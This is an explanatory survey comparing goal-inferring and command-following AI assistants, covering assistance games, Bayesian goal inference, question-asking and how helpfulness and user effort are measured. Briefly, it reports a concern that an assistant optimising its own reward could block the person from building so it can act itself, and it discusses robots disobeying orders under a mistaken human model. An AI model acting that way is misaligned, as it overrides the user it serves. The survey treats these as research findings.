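# Assistants that infer goals compared with assistants that follow commands: the experiments

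## What goal-inferring and command-following assistants are

AI assistants, which may be programs or robots, differ in how they decide what to do for a user. A command-following assistant carries out the user's explicit instruction without reasoning about the goal behind it. A goal-inferring assistant cannot observe the user's goal directly, so it assigns a probability to each goal the user might have and picks the actions that best serve the user's goal. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and human–computer interaction have worked on both kinds since the 2000s, along with several that are neither, and have run experiments to find out which leaves people better off.

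House building makes the difference easy to see. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a person and a helper building a house together in a version of the block game Minecraft. The person works from a blueprint. The helper can place and break blocks but cannot see the blueprint, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Suppose the person has just laid a rectangle of stone on the grass. What the helper does next depends on how its designers built it.

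### Four kinds of helper

A command-following helper does nothing until it receives an order. Told to "put a plank left of the door", it puts one plank there. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines the pure form as a "blindly obedient" robot, which at every step takes the action named in the latest order. The person keeps full control but has to give an instruction for every block, and the helper carries out mistaken orders too.

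An imitating helper copies recorded human behaviour, a technique known as behaviour cloning. If the recordings show builders at work, the helper predicts the builder's next move and makes it, much as the programming tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The recordings can instead show skilled helpers at work. Training a pretrained model on these is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a standard step in making chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues object that autocomplete replaces the user's actions, when an assistant should complement them. For example, if the person is about to lay a block at the north wall, the autocompleting helper lays that same block, even when help would be more useful at the south wall.

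Reward learning estimates a reward function (a rule that scores what the helper does) before this particular builder turns up. People compare samples of a helper's behaviour, a program estimates the function from their choices, and training then pushes the helper towards high scores. The familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most chatbot makers have used. The reward can reflect general lessons, such as leaving finished walls alone, but it contains no separate estimate of the goal for this house. A large model trained this way may still infer a user's aim from the conversation. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, though, rating single responses discourages the model from asking questions or hedging when the aim is unclear.

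A goal-inferring helper treats the stone rectangle as evidence of which house is wanted. It considers houses with that footprint more probable and rules out the rest. It can start digging out the ground inside the rectangle at once, because nearly all the remaining houses need a floor there, and leave the windows until it has seen more.

Working systems often combine the two approaches. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that takes spoken requests, as a command follower does, but also considers where the speaker seems to be heading. When the speaker asks "Can you pass me the red key?", the assistant uses that information to choose one of several red keys.

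### The assistance game

The usual mathematical model of the house-building situation is the assistance game, a two-player game in which the person and the assistant share one reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. Each state $s$ describes everything visible, here the grid of blocks, where both players stand and what they carry. The person chooses from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^H$ and the assistant from a set $\mathcal{A}^R$, which may differ. The hidden goal $\theta$ (the blueprint) comes from a known probability distribution at the start and does not change. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. In the Minecraft game, the shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is +1 for a correct placement or removal and −1 for a wrong one.

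Each player has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on the history $h_t$ of states and actions so far, since $\theta$ is out of its sight. If $r_t$ stands for the shared reward at step $t$, the pair earns the joint return

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\right],$$

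the expected total of the shared reward over $T$ steps, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. There is no term in $J$ for obedience or for the user's approval. An assistant that maximises $J$ obeys, asks or defers only as far as doing so raises the reward that $\theta$ fixes. During training the designers draw the goal themselves and can score the assistant against it. With a real user nobody can, and the assistant has only its belief to go on.

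$J$ depends on two policies, but a designer controls only the assistant's. Designers usually handle this by fixing a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do, and then searching for the assistant policy that gives the highest $J$ when paired with it. For any state and goal, the model gives the probability of each human move, and therefore of each next state, so the person can be treated as part of the environment. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans while part of the state is hidden. Here the agent is the assistant, which observes the grid but not $\theta$, and $\theta$ stays constant throughout the task. The person's moves both build the house and give the assistant evidence about the blueprint.

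Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the stronger result that even if the person and robot could agree on both policies beforehand, finding the best pair still reduces to a POMDP, with one hidden state for every combination of world state and goal. In at least one best pair, the robot's choice depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, so it can ignore the rest of the history. Cooperative games where each side holds private information are, in general, exponentially harder to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is the goal, which the person knows from the start.

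### One block as evidence

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small building task to show how an assistant's belief about a person's goal changes. One block is stacked on another, and the person wants to build one of two four-block shapes. The first, an L, needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs the next block at the side. The person places a block at the side.

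Suppose the robot assumes that people always make a move that is best for their goal when working alone, and choose evenly between equally good moves. Someone who wants the rival shape would then place the side block with probability 1, and someone who wants the L with probability ½. If the robot's belief in the rival shape was $b$ beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

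If the belief starts at $b = 0.5$, it rises to 0.67 and the robot helps with the rival shape. If it starts at $b = 0.3$, it rises to only 0.46. The L is still the more likely goal, so the robot finishes an L, even though the person wanted the rival shape and made the one correct move towards it. This always happens when the starting belief is below one third. The alternative move, placing a block on top, fits only the L and would lower the belief. The person therefore cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape at that step, and assuming an even more rational person does not help.

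Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted the L and knew that a robot was watching would put the block on top, because that move fits only the L. If the person puts the block on the side instead, the robot infers that they want the other shape. One move is enough to identify the goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. The proof covers tasks in which each goal has its own move to signal it. Earlier researchers had doubted such robots because they rely on the user intending to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is more responsive to the person's moves even when that assumption is wrong.

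A goal-inferring assistant should treat only the person's moves as evidence of their goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that also updates on its own behaviour may infer from its inactivity so far that the person's goal needs no help.

### Acting, waiting and asking

An assistant that has inferred a likely goal must still decide whether to act, wait or ask. Suppose it could lay a wall of ten blocks in one of two places, and gives the likelier place a probability $p$. Each option can be scored by how many placements it saves the person. A right guess scores ten, and a wrong guess scores minus ten because the person must break ten blocks and still build the wall. Acting at once therefore saves $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ placements on average. If the assistant waits, the person lays two blocks, which reveals the plan, and the assistant lays the other eight, saving eight.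 If it asks, it learns the answer and lays all ten, saving ten minus the effort the person spends reading the question and replying.

| Belief in the likelier place | Act now | Wait and watch | Ask (costs 1) | Ask (costs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 85% | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

If a question places little burden on the person, the assistant should ask until it is 95% sure of the goal and then act. If the burden is high, it should never ask, and should watch until it is 90% sure. The value of waiting depends on how much of the job is left once the person's goal becomes clear. The helper in *MindZero* (2026) must work out which two coloured blocks a person is putting together. At every step, it risks either guessing too late to help much or guessing wrong early on and going after the wrong blocks before it turns back.

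The calculation changes if the person can interrupt. Suppose the assistant lays one block, the person breaks it if it is in the wrong place, and the assistant then builds the whole wall correctly. A wrong first guess now wastes one placement instead of ten, so acting is worth $10p + 9(1-p)$, or $9 + p$. At 67% that is 9.67, which is better than asking even the question with the smaller penalty.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure for language-model assistants. A language model proposes a few possible user intents and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For a candidate question, the procedure simulates the user's answer under different intents, updates the weights, and estimates how good the assistant's next action would then be. It makes the same estimate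 for acting first and being corrected afterwards. The assistant asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after subtracting the burden of each option. Many earlier systems chose the question that would reduce uncertainty most, which can mean asking about something that doesn't yet affect the job, such as the colour of a door before the foundations are laid.

On a household planning benchmark, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users, and the assistant knew in advance how much a question would burden them, which no assistant knows about a real person. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

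### When obeying is enough

An order is also evidence about the person's goal, and Milli and colleagues used this idea to study what is lost when a robot obeys blindly. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot may comply or do something else. They proved that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person always gives the best order. If orders are never wrong, the only goals still possible are those under which every order so far was the best choice, so the latest order is the best action under all of them. Once the person makes errors, a robot that combines evidence from many orders can infer the goal and do better than it would by following any single order.

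The robot gains only when it disobeys, and it gains more when the person makes more errors, although a more erratic person also takes longer to learn from. The theorem assumes that the robot has the right model of the person and that one round does not affect the next. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should, and plain obedience can work better. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should for now err on the side of obedience.

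### Where the framework came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) introduced the framework as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden part was the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named it the hidden-goal Markov decision process. The fullest account is a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, with the same title as the 2007 paper. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. The goal might be a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. The user's policy is given as part of the environment and need not be good.

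Solving such a problem exactly is PSPACE-complete even in a world without chance events, so no efficient general method is known. The article therefore considers an easier case, in which the user takes up useful help and can ignore the rest without penalty. In this case, a simple one-step lookahead rule does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of initial uncertainty that equals four bits for sixteen equally likely goals.

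Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour on the assumption that the person acts as well as possible and ignores the observer. In their version, the person is a second player with a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no initial leaning would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that expects to learn from the choice can then infer that the person is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

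Theorists have since turned to pairs who work together repeatedly. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

### What the experiments compare against

Experiments on goal-inferring assistants have no standard baseline. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, attribute this to the field's split across disciplines with different vocabularies and aims, which makes it hard to compare systems or reuse one as a baseline for another. Pure command followers are especially rare as baselines. Milli and colleagues use one in an abstract simulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close with a language model that takes instructions literally. They also test GPT-4V, which is now several generations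 old, and an assistant that ignores language. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mostly use other policies for deciding when to ask as their baselines, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare one goal-inferring robot with another.

"Outperforms the baseline" can therefore mean different things in different studies. In the Minecraft experiment, the baselines were an autocompleting helper and one fine-tuned on a human expert's play. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full RLHF because raters would have had to judge single actions. Over half of these were movements, and it is unclear whether a step left is more useful than a step up. They didn't test a command follower either. Players in that game can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so they can't send the helper commands, and the experiment doesn't show how well a command follower would have done.

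## How helpfulness and user effort are measured

Whether an assistant beats its baseline also depends on what the researchers count. Suppose a user is building a house of 200 blocks. Alone, the user needs 200 actions of 2 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. With an assistant that places 60 blocks correctly and 10 wrongly, the user places the other 140 blocks and breaks the 10 wrong ones, which takes 150 actions and 300 seconds. But the assistant also interrupts the user twenty times, and each time the user spends 6 seconds working out what it has done. That adds 120 seconds, which brings the user's total to 420.

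| Measure | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the goal completed | 100% | 100% |
| Share completed by the assistant, minus its mistakes | – | 25% |
| User's actions | 200 | 150 |
| Session time | 400 s | 420 s |
| Speedup | – | −4.8% |

The user takes a quarter fewer actions and finishes 20 seconds later. Researchers would call this assistant helpful if they counted only actions, but a hindrance if they measured only time. The user would still finish early with 16 interruptions, but would finish late with 17.

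### Who did the work

The share of the goal completed measures how much of the house is finished at the end, whether the user or the assistant built it. It can hardly rise if people would finish the house alone anyway. It is mainly a check on the other numbers, because a user also takes fewer actions when the pair leaves the house unfinished. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore look for pairs that complete at least as much of the house as the person would alone, with fewer human actions.

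The share completed by the assistant is based on its correct blocks minus its mistakes, so it can be negative. One assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained scored −14.4%.

A high share does not prove that the person benefited. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people and AI agents played a game of intercepting targets. An agent that ignored its partner's intentions scored well, but people performed worst alongside it. Laidlaw and colleagues see a similar danger in training an assistant only on the reward from its own actions. It could earn more reward by stopping the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

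The number of human actions is a closer measure of the person's effort. In the Minecraft study, it includes placing and breaking blocks but not walking, looking around or thinking. For real participants, Laidlaw and colleagues divide it by the number of actions the same person needed when working alone, so that clumsy and skilled builders can be compared. The invented user scores 0.75 on this ratio. The measure gives every action the same weight, however hard the user had to think about it, and does not count the 120 seconds of interruptions.

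### Where the time went

Speedup compares the time the person needs alone with the time the pair needs together. *MindZero* defines it as

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_\text{alone}}{T_\text{together}} - 1,$$

where $T_\text{alone}$ is the time with the helper standing still. For the invented session this gives 400/420 − 1, or −4.8%.

Other researchers invert the fraction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the percentage change in completion time, which is +5% for the same session. An assistant that halves the time scores +100% on the first formula and −50% on the second.

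Neither formula measures how the time feels or what it produces. Someone with painful hands might gladly accept 20 extra seconds in exchange for 50 fewer actions. Faster work can also be less valuable. METR (2026), the organisation behind the developer study, surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR had expected such a gap, because people take on jobs that AI makes quick but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

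Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, divided programmers' sessions with an AI assistant into single exchanges and timed two parts of each. Expression time is how long the user takes to write a message to the assistant, and interpretation time is how long the user takes to read the assistant's reply or its change to the code. A session's total time does not show which part was slow. In the invented session, the user never asks for anything, so expression time is zero and all 120 extra seconds are interpretation time.

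Both times cover a single exchange, so an assistant with short exchanges can still take more of the user's time overall if it starts many of them. The programmers took longer to interpret each response from the version that waited for requests than from the two that intervened without being asked, so unrequested help is not always slower to take in.

Pu and colleagues also counted disruptions, in which the assistant steps in unasked and the user turns to look, finds the intervention unhelpful, and dismisses or undoes it. The count leaves out badly timed suggestions that the user keeps, and it gives a glance the same weight as a lost train of thought.

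### The cost of conversation

When the user and the assistant mainly talk, actions are a poor unit. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, count text instead. Their cost to the person is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user writes, plus half the number that the assistant writes, because reading is faster than composing. They then score each session as

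$$P = z(Q) - z(C),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the result, $C$ is the cost, and $z$ counts standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session one standard deviation better than average and two standard deviations more costly scores −1.

They applied the score to 184 sessions of travel planning, data analysis and literature review, and to 42 sessions in which people made charts with GPT-5.1. Among top-quality travel plans, the measured user effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference that a quality score alone would not show. Longer conversations were associated with better literature reviews (a correlation of 0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so applying the same length penalty to every task would be unfair to assistants on some of them.

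The assistant asked about 1.8 probing questions per session in both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of sessions. These questions made up 44% of its turns in the highest quarter and 27% in the lowest because the high-scoring sessions were shorter, and the score itself rewards short sessions. Imai and colleagues take the larger share as a reason to design assistants that ask early. Only an experiment that varies how often the assistant asks could show that the questions saved effort, and they call for one. They also acknowledge that token counts do not measure attention, frustration or the work of checking whether an answer is right.

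*Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) proposes five measures of how an analyst and an agent work together: complementarity, intervention efficiency, appropriate reliance, knowledge retention and agency. In the sessions it considers, the agent proposes a view of some data and the analyst accepts, rejects or modifies it. A program can compute the first four measures from the session logs alone. So far Li and Nakahara have tried these only on a simulated analyst whose behaviour they set themselves. The measures responded to the differences built into that behaviour, but it is still unknown whether they reveal anything about real analysts.

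### Ratings and workload questionnaires

Researchers can also ask people directly. Participants in the Minecraft study rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and how much they agreed with statements about it, such as that it understood their intentions. To measure effort, researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. *NASA-TLX Web App* (Sermuga Pandian and Suleri, 2020) describes how people rate a task on six dimensions: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, frustration, effort and their own performance. The original procedure weighted the answers to give one overall score. Because people fill it in from memory after the task (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026), that score cannot show which moment of the session was tiring. *Synthetic TLX* also reports that some scholars suspect researchers now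 use the index partly out of habit.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that ratings often disagree with objective measures. Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on their own software projects, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones probably do save such developers time, but the difference between the estimated and measured times is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on impressions.

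People can also underrate help. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 297 office workers. Some were randomly given a writing assistant that made them specify their goal and break up the task before it drafted anything. They wrote better briefs than workers with the ordinary version, but rated the AI as less helpful and reported a higher mental load. An assistant that asks clarifying questions makes a similar demand on its users, so they may underrate it too.

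Imai and colleagues tested whether people rate an assistant lower when it wastes their effort. Comparing sessions of similar quality, they found that only one of six kinds of rating, satisfaction, reliably fell as effort rose (a correlation of −0.24). Confidence in the result rose with effort (0.41), perhaps because people trust what they have worked for. None of the six had a correlation above 0.14 with the quality of the result, which a language model scored against a rubric. Two teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant if one asked about satisfaction and the other about confidence. The effort people report may also not match the time they spend making requests. Programmers in Pu and colleagues' study described prompting as the most effortful way to work, although the time spent expressing requests did not differ significantly between versions of the assistant.

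*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends combining task outcomes with validated questionnaires and choosing measures that suit the kind of work. Smooth turn-taking would matter most for an assistant that works alongside the user in real time, while ease of revision would matter most for one that drafts a document for the user to edit later.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison needs a condition with no assistant, because one assistant can beat another while both slow the person down. This condition is becoming harder to run. When METR began repeating its developer experiment in August 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report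 their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each figure includes a small slowdown. METR (2026) considers both figures likely underestimates because the people and tasks with the most to gain had dropped out. Some researchers instead ask participants to estimate their time. Participants in *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark for people working with AI agents, state how many hours a problem takes them, or would take them, without the agent. A speedup calculated from such answers is weak evidence, given how far the developers misjudged their own time.

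Using the same participants in every condition keeps differences in skill from distorting the result, but people get better with practice. Laidlaw and colleagues had each of 16 people build one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with each of two AI assistants and with a human expert. If everyone had used the goal-inferring assistant last, practice would have improved its results. A Latin square prevents this by placing each condition equally often in each position. Without such balancing, results are hard to interpret. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who had rated an older web-browsing agent returned to rate a new one, and gave it ratings that were on average 36.8% higher. Some of that rise may come from familiarity with the task or the expectation that a new version will be better.

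Balancing the order of conditions does not help when one condition changes how people behave in the next. The workers in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment kept writing better briefs after the prompts to plan stopped. If the same people had then been the comparison group, the ordinary assistant would have looked better than it was. Kewenig and colleagues avoided this by putting different people in each group, which requires many more participants.

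Expectations are another source of error. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), some people solving word puzzles believed that an adaptive AI was helping them. There was no AI, but the belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when they were told to expect poor results from it.

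Laidlaw and colleagues did not tell participants which of the three assistants they had, or whether the assistants differed. This keeps participants' expectations from biasing the comparison between assistants, but not the comparison with working alone, because people notice when they have no assistant. A sham assistant that does nothing useful would be a better control for the second comparison.

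Finally, both assistants should have the same information and training data, or researchers cannot tell which difference affected the results. In a household test with 12 people, *MindZero* kept the helper's planning program fixed and changed only the model that inferred the goal. Its simulated block-moving test was less even, because only the trained model's instructions included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer block first.

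Equal training data is harder to arrange, because different methods learn from different kinds of data. The two AI assistants in the Minecraft study used the same 18 recorded building sessions. But only the goal-inferring assistant also practised in simulated games that scored its moves against the true blueprint, so any advantage it has could come from its goal inference, that practice, or both.

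## Experiments in small simulated worlds and kitchens

In a small enough world, researchers can compare assistants without training them. They list every goal the person might have, write down how the person would act under each, and calculate the assistant's best move exactly or almost exactly. Any difference between two assistants comes from how they are set up to decide, not from unequal practice or data. But because the researchers supply the goals and the human model themselves, the results can show which behaviours follow from an objective, but not whether those behaviours would persist with real people and open-ended goals. Laidlaw and colleagues write that, until the Minecraft experiment, researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

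### Baking before the answer arrives

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares goal inference with reward learning. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has two modules. One estimates the reward by questioning or watching the person, and its estimate can be a set of probabilities. The other uses that estimate to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In an assistance game, a single module does both jobs, so it can plan to find something out later.

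In Shah's example, a robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office and out of reach. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes 30 minutes, the filling takes 10, and Alice gets home in 40. A reward learner has to finish learning before it starts baking. If it starts now, a pie is ready after 40 minutes, with a one-in-three chance of being the right one. If it waits to ask her, the pie is right but takes 80 minutes. The goal-inferring robot makes the crust, waits ten minutes, asks, and adds the filling, so the right pie is ready after 50 minutes.

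One possible fix is to alternate between learning and acting, with ten steps of each. Shah and colleagues examined this because people kept suggesting it, and concluded that it doesn't work. The two modules still plan separately. The acting module's plan doesn't account for getting an answer later, so nothing makes it stop after the crust, and if its turn lasts long enough it will guess a filling.

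The split also affects which questions the robot asks. A robot that aims only to improve its estimate of the reward might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed, because all three answers reveal something about her preferences. If its only aim were to reduce uncertainty, it would ask about eight equally likely paint colours before three equally likely fillings, because the answer about paint provides more information (3 bits compared with about 1.6). A robot that plans its questions together with its actions expects to bake and not to paint, so it asks about the filling. It can put off the question about Martians until a landing looks likely.

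The robot can also infer what to do from Alice's own movements. It might begin by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever she is planning. When she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner that watched her bake from start to finish could help the next time, but not with this pie. Shah adds that this only works if the robot already understands kitchens, and the goals people tend to have in them, well enough to act with confidence.

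Part of this result follows from the definitions. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game restricted so that all communication happens before any other action. Removing a restriction cannot make the best available policy worse, so with the same human model, the best assistant always does at least as well as the best reward learner. The kitchen examples show where it does strictly better.

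Shah acknowledges a gap between this argument, which concerns mathematically optimal agents, and a working robot. Finding the optimal behaviour requires updating a probability for every reward Alice might have, which is not feasible for a long list. A crude goal-inferring assistant could still do worse than a well-built reward learner. The comparison also concerns how a system reasons when it runs, not how its makers trained it. Training on human feedback can produce either kind of system, so the result is not by itself evidence against chatbots trained with RLHF.

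### Opening doors for real players

Fern and colleagues had already tried goal-inferring assistants on people, using two simple computer games: one set in a kitchen and one in which the assistant is a doorman who opens doors. The assistant had to infer the player's goal from their moves and, as Fern and colleagues put it in the 2007 version, keep the overall cost as low as possible. In both games it substantially reduced the players' work.

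Their other test came from ordinary office work. A user looks through folders to open or save a file, and the assistant offers shortcuts to the folder it expects the user to want. This test was harder because they compared their general method with an assistant that Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had designed by hand for the same job. The general method compared favourably with it.

An assistant starts with no model of a new user. Fern and colleagues have it first assume that the user is close to rational, and so more likely to make good moves than bad ones, then revise the model as it observes the user. If the assumption is roughly right, the assistant needs only a short period of observation. They concede that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled all three tasks, but they wanted a single method that designers could reuse without writing new rules for each job. Their experiments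 therefore show that explicit goal inference can save people work, but not that it was necessary for these tasks.

The theory behind the experiments explains why kitchens and doors suit this kind of assistant. The proof that the general problem is intractable relies on a case in which the person's moves reveal practically nothing about the goal until the very end, when it is too late to help. People fetching ingredients reveal their goals much sooner. For the easier case, where useless help carries no penalty, Fern and colleagues also found a rule that works without knowing which goals are common. Its expected shortfall, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, so going from a thousand folders to a million would roughly double it.

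The doorman comes close to meeting that condition, since opening a door that nobody uses does little harm, but the builder does not, because someone has to break any block it misplaces.

### Cooking so that the robot can tell

Fern and colleagues treat the person's behaviour as fixed. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a cooking game in which the person also adapts to the robot. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. In each round, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. They score 1 if they end up with the ingredients for the dish the person wants, and 0 otherwise.

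Suppose there are two rounds, the recipes are equally likely, and the robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. The person wants soup. For someone cooking alone, bread, meat and tomatoes are equally good places to start. But if this person starts with bread, a robot that expects people to ignore it will reason as follows. Someone making a sandwich picks bread half the time, and someone making soup picks it a third of the time, so the probability of a sandwich is

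$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac13} = 0.6.$$

The robot adds a second unit of bread and ruins the soup. If the person starts with tomatoes instead, soup is the only meal that fits. A person who wants soup and takes the robot into account will start with tomatoes. A robot that expects this can treat bread as a sure sign of a sandwich.

Here the person gives up no reward by signaling. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the person sometimes gives up some reward to signal, as in the paperclip example, but the pair still earns more overall.

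The two-recipe kitchen is a weak test of inference, though, because the robot can help make either recipe correctly without knowing which one the person wants. It can prepare meat and then bread, whatever happens, and leave the person to add either one more unit of bread or two of tomatoes. As with the pie crust, the robot can help without inferring the goal as long as there is still work that every recipe shares.

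Malik and colleagues' main contribution was to make larger kitchens solvable. The older method searched over every rule that the person might use to turn a recipe into a move. With four possible moves and two recipes there are $4^2 = 16$ such rules, which together with the robot's four moves makes 64 combinations to consider at each step. With ten recipes there are over four million. Malik and colleagues noticed that most of the rules are irrelevant. While planning, the program already knows how the robot intends to respond to each move the person might make, so it can calculate what each move is worth to a person with a given goal:

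$$Q_H(s, a^H) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

Here the state $s$ includes the recipe the person wants, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's moves, and $T$ is the probability of reaching the next state $s'$. $v(a^H)$ is the robot's plan after seeing the person's move, and $\alpha$ is the value of following that plan from $s'$. The program keeps only the person's best move for each recipe, so it has to search over only the robot's four moves. The answer is still optimal, and computing it exactly became several orders of magnitude faster.

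The same step lets the program model people who don't always choose the best move. In this model, they choose each move with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_H)$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more consistent person. If tomatoes are worth 1 to the person and bread is worth 0.5, someone with $\beta = 1$ picks tomatoes over bread 62% of the time, and someone with $\beta = 10$ does so 99% of the time. But because $Q_H$ depends on how the robot will respond, the model assumes that even a careless person understands the robot's plans well enough to teach it, which is a lot to expect of a new user.

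### Identifying the goal in one move

Even with this improvement, planning takes too long for a robot to do while someone waits. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of games in which planning is quick. Their robot first imagines a person who ignores robots, then a naive robot that learns from that person, and then a person who knows they are dealing with the naive robot. It treats its actual user as that last person.

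In their task of stacking blocks into either an L or a rival shape, a block on top fits only the L. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1, with one block left for each player to place. Suppose the naive robot starts with a 20% belief in the rival shape and picks its moves with $\beta = 1$. Their formulas then give the person these expected scores:

| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
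|---|---|---|
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| The rival shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |

Each goal now has a different best move, although either move would work equally well for someone building the L alone. The real robot can therefore treat a block at the side as a request for the rival shape. This works only because the naive robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always acted on its best guess, it would finish the L after either move, the scores in each row would be equal, and the real robot could learn nothing from the person's choice.

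One move is decisive only if the person chooses with near-perfect consistency. Under the same formulas, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the rival shape from 20% to 95% for a person with $\beta = 10$, but only to 31% for a person with $\beta = 1$, and in that second case the robot still builds the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their method by calculation on this one task, so nobody yet knows how consistent people are when they stack blocks next to such a robot.

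Their paper adds an exact answer that takes little computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves each player has, about as fast as planning for a known goal. But the method requires every goal to have its own move, and making that move must not set the person back. A kitchen with ten recipes and four possible moves cannot meet the first condition, and neither can a Minecraft plot with more possible houses than anyone could list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not cover games where one move fits several goals, which they leave to future work.

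### A limit of 63%

When there are more goals than signals, the person and the assistant have to decide which goals each signal will stand for. In the other paper of July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how a pair can learn to do this over many rounds. In each round, the person has a new preference and makes a move. The assistant sees the move but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

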